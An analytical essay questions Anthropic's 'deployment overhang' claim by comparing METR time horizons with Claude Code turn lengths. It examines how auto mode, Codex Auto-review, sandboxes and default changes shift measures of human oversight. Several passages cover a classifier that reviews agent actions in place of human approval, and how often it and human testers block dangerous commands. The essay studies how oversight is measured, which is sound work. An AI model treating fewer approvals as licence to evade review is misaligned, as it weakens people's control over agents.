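Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for a gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. As evidence, it cites the smooth rise and its staff's results from August to December 2025, when success on the hardest internal tasks doubled and interventions per session fell. But staff had better models in December than in August, so the same results would appear without any overhang if staff had let each model do as much as it could.

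Anthropic then compares its turn lengths with an estimate from METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes.

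The five hours is how long the task would take a person, and the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. An agent seven times as fast as a person would need about 43 minutes for a five-hour task:

300 minutes ÷ 7 ≈ 43 minutes

At that speed, there would be no gap between Claude Code's longest turns and METR's estimate. At three times human speed, the task would take 100 minutes, and some of the gap would remain.

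Anthropic writes in a footnote, "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics," and says it includes the comparison to help readers who wonder why its numbers are so much lower. But in the main text it concludes that the two measures together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The caution in the footnote is justified, so that conclusion needs other evidence.

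METR's test conditions also differ from those of real work. The tasks are self-contained, a program can score most of them, and failures do no harm. A developer whose agent can access a customer database has good reason to supervise it on a job it fails half the time. Part of any overhang may therefore come from developers' sensible caution.

A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users would need to know which kind of task they have before they could safely leave the agent unattended.

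Claude Code's median turn lasts around 45 seconds, which is much further from five hours, but mostly because people ask for small things, such as where a function is defined. A short turn on a request like that doesn't mean the user is limiting how long the model works.

The software's default settings may have caused some of the gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default, which required them to approve every file write and shell command. Even a developer who fully trusted the model would have had short unattended runs until they changed the settings.

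### METR's later estimates

METR's estimates have since risen and become less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and rougher estimates of how long they take people. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that last eight hours or more.

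METR's analysis also affects the horizons it reports. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The work a developer might leave to an unattended agent often needs such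 judgment, and no test can confirm that the result is good.

Task lengths measured in human time can't be compared directly with turn lengths, because human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

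The level of METR's time horizon estimates is also less reliable than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours. An overhang is a difference in level, so it depends on the less reliable part of METR's results.

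Some evidence suggests that models can do less on real work than METR's tasks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for matched models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style horizons by converting models' scores on a general capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

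OpenAI's results support the same conclusion without any conversion. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention, which implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. If this kind of work is the standard, models have much less unused capacity than METR's figures suggest, and users who keep intervening may be judging them about right.

### Product changes and the measures they move

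The makers of coding agents changed their products repeatedly during the period these figures cover. The table shows how each change would affect three measures if users' habits and tasks stayed the same.

| Change | Date | Human approvals | Actions between human inputs | Turn length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Mode in Claude Code | In use by February 2026 | One more, for the plan | Fewer before the plan, possibly more after it | Shorter or longer |
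| Subagents in Claude Code | In use by February 2026 | Little change | Fewer if only the main agent's actions count, otherwise more | Shorter when they work in parallel |
| Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No change | No change | Shorter |
| Sandbox access controls in Cursor 2.5 | 17 February 2026 | Depends on what they allow | More if approvals count as input and become rarer | Shorter if waiting counts |
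| Auto mode in Claude Code, as an option | March 2026 | Far fewer | More | Less waiting, but longer stretches of work |
| Auto-review in Codex | April 2026 | About 200 times fewer stops | More if approvals count as input | Less waiting, plus a little time for the review |
| Auto mode as the default on several plans | 14 August 2026 | Far fewer, for more users | More | Less waiting, but longer stretches of work |
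| Faster output from Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No change | No change | Shorter |

The changes often have opposite effects, so a trend can stay flat because two large effects cancel out. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than the previous version. If model output takes up 41% of a turn, as in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a 30% speedup would shorten the same turn by about 9%. If a user's turns stayed the same length after switching, each would contain roughly 10% more work. Users can also pay double for a further 2.5-fold increase in output speed.

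Sandboxes mainly affect approvals. OpenAI (2026) says it adds known development folders to its staff's Codex sandbox and lets common commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside it without approval. Administrators can also set requirements that users cannot override. If they let one more harmless command run without approval, employees would see fewer prompts even if they trusted Codex no more than before.

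Automated review has a larger effect. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In OpenAI's internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have stopped the agent once every 14 actions on average, and Auto-review stopped it once every 3,333:

10,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 14

10,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 3,333

Turning on Auto-review would immediately make users' chains of actions much longer if the company counts approvals as human input, but might not change them at all if it doesn't.

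Claude Code's auto mode can also lengthen turns, so a rise in turn length after March 2026 could come from the new setting even if the model and users' trust stayed the same.

### How a new default breaks a series

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users and administrators who had pinned another setting kept it (Hall 2026, *PSA*). In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

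Large organizations still seem to be waiting for auto mode to become the default. In August, Anthropic planned to make it the default within about a month for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. In its 22 October update, Anthropic still described the Enterprise change as upcoming and promised to email administrators beforehand. Anthropic's *Release notes* list no such change up to 30 November, but this is weak evidence of a delay because they also omit the October rollout on the other plans.

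A session without permission prompts used to mean, usually, that the user had changed a setting or that the agent had done nothing that required approval. Since 14 August, it may mean only that the user kept the default. Vonk chose auto mode in June, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the default now also covers people who never thought about it. Their sessions could look identical to Vonk's in the logs.

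The change in default could have a very large effect on a trend. Suppose users choose to run 30% of sessions without routine prompts, pin Manual mode for another 10%, and never touch the setting for the remaining 60%. When the default changes, the share of sessions without routine prompts rises from 30% to 90%, even though no user has changed a setting. Anyone who combined the figures from before and after August into one trend line would see what looked like a sudden surge in trust.

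The share of users who switch back to Manual mode would be much more informative than the share who stay in auto mode, because switching is still a choice, while people often keep a default out of habit or because they don't know they can change it.

Allow-rules also become harder to interpret. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one allowing every Python command, and sends the commands they cover to the classifier instead. The rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again in other modes. The share of users with a very broad rule could therefore keep rising while fewer of those rules have any effect.

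In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of a human. At Gusto, a payroll software company, it has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. A count of manual approvals would be zero in both auto mode and bypass mode, even though bypass mode has no such check.

Auto mode may even block dangerous commands more reliably than people do. Anthropic had an outside vendor pay 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on theirs, and Anthropic published the result to justify the new default. But the gap is large enough that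 a fall in human approvals alone should not count as a fall in oversight.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Enterprise customers got the new default later than Team customers, so Anthropic could compare the two groups. It could follow people who were already using Claude Code in July and measure how much each group's turns had changed by September. Suppose the longest turns grew by 30% among Team users and 10% among Enterprise users. New models and the end of the summer holidays would affect both groups, so they would explain roughly 10 points of the Team increase, and the new default would explain most of the other 20.

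This comparison works only if the two groups had been changing at a similar rate before August. Anthropic would also have to leave out Enterprise organizations whose administrators had turned auto mode on for everyone. Price is another complication, because Anthropic stopped charging Team users for the classifier's extra tokens a week before the default changed.

A randomized experiment would separate the effects of the setting and the model more clearly. A company could measure the effect of the setting by randomly assigning similar users to Manual or auto mode, with the same model and the same kinds of task. To measure the effect of the model, it would keep the setting fixed and vary the model.

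METR has piloted the second design, though to measure productivity. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour performance. If METR also recorded prompts, interruptions and turn lengths, the experiment would show whether people leave a better model alone for longer on the same task. A difference in the first hour would be hard to attribute to trust built up through use.

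Trust is the hardest of the three to isolate. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months while the model, the settings and the difficulty of their tasks stayed the same. Participants would have to agree not to upgrade, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If turns still got longer, the users must have changed, but they might have learned to write better instructions rather than come to trust the agent more. Recording how much of the finished code they opened and read would help distinguish the two.
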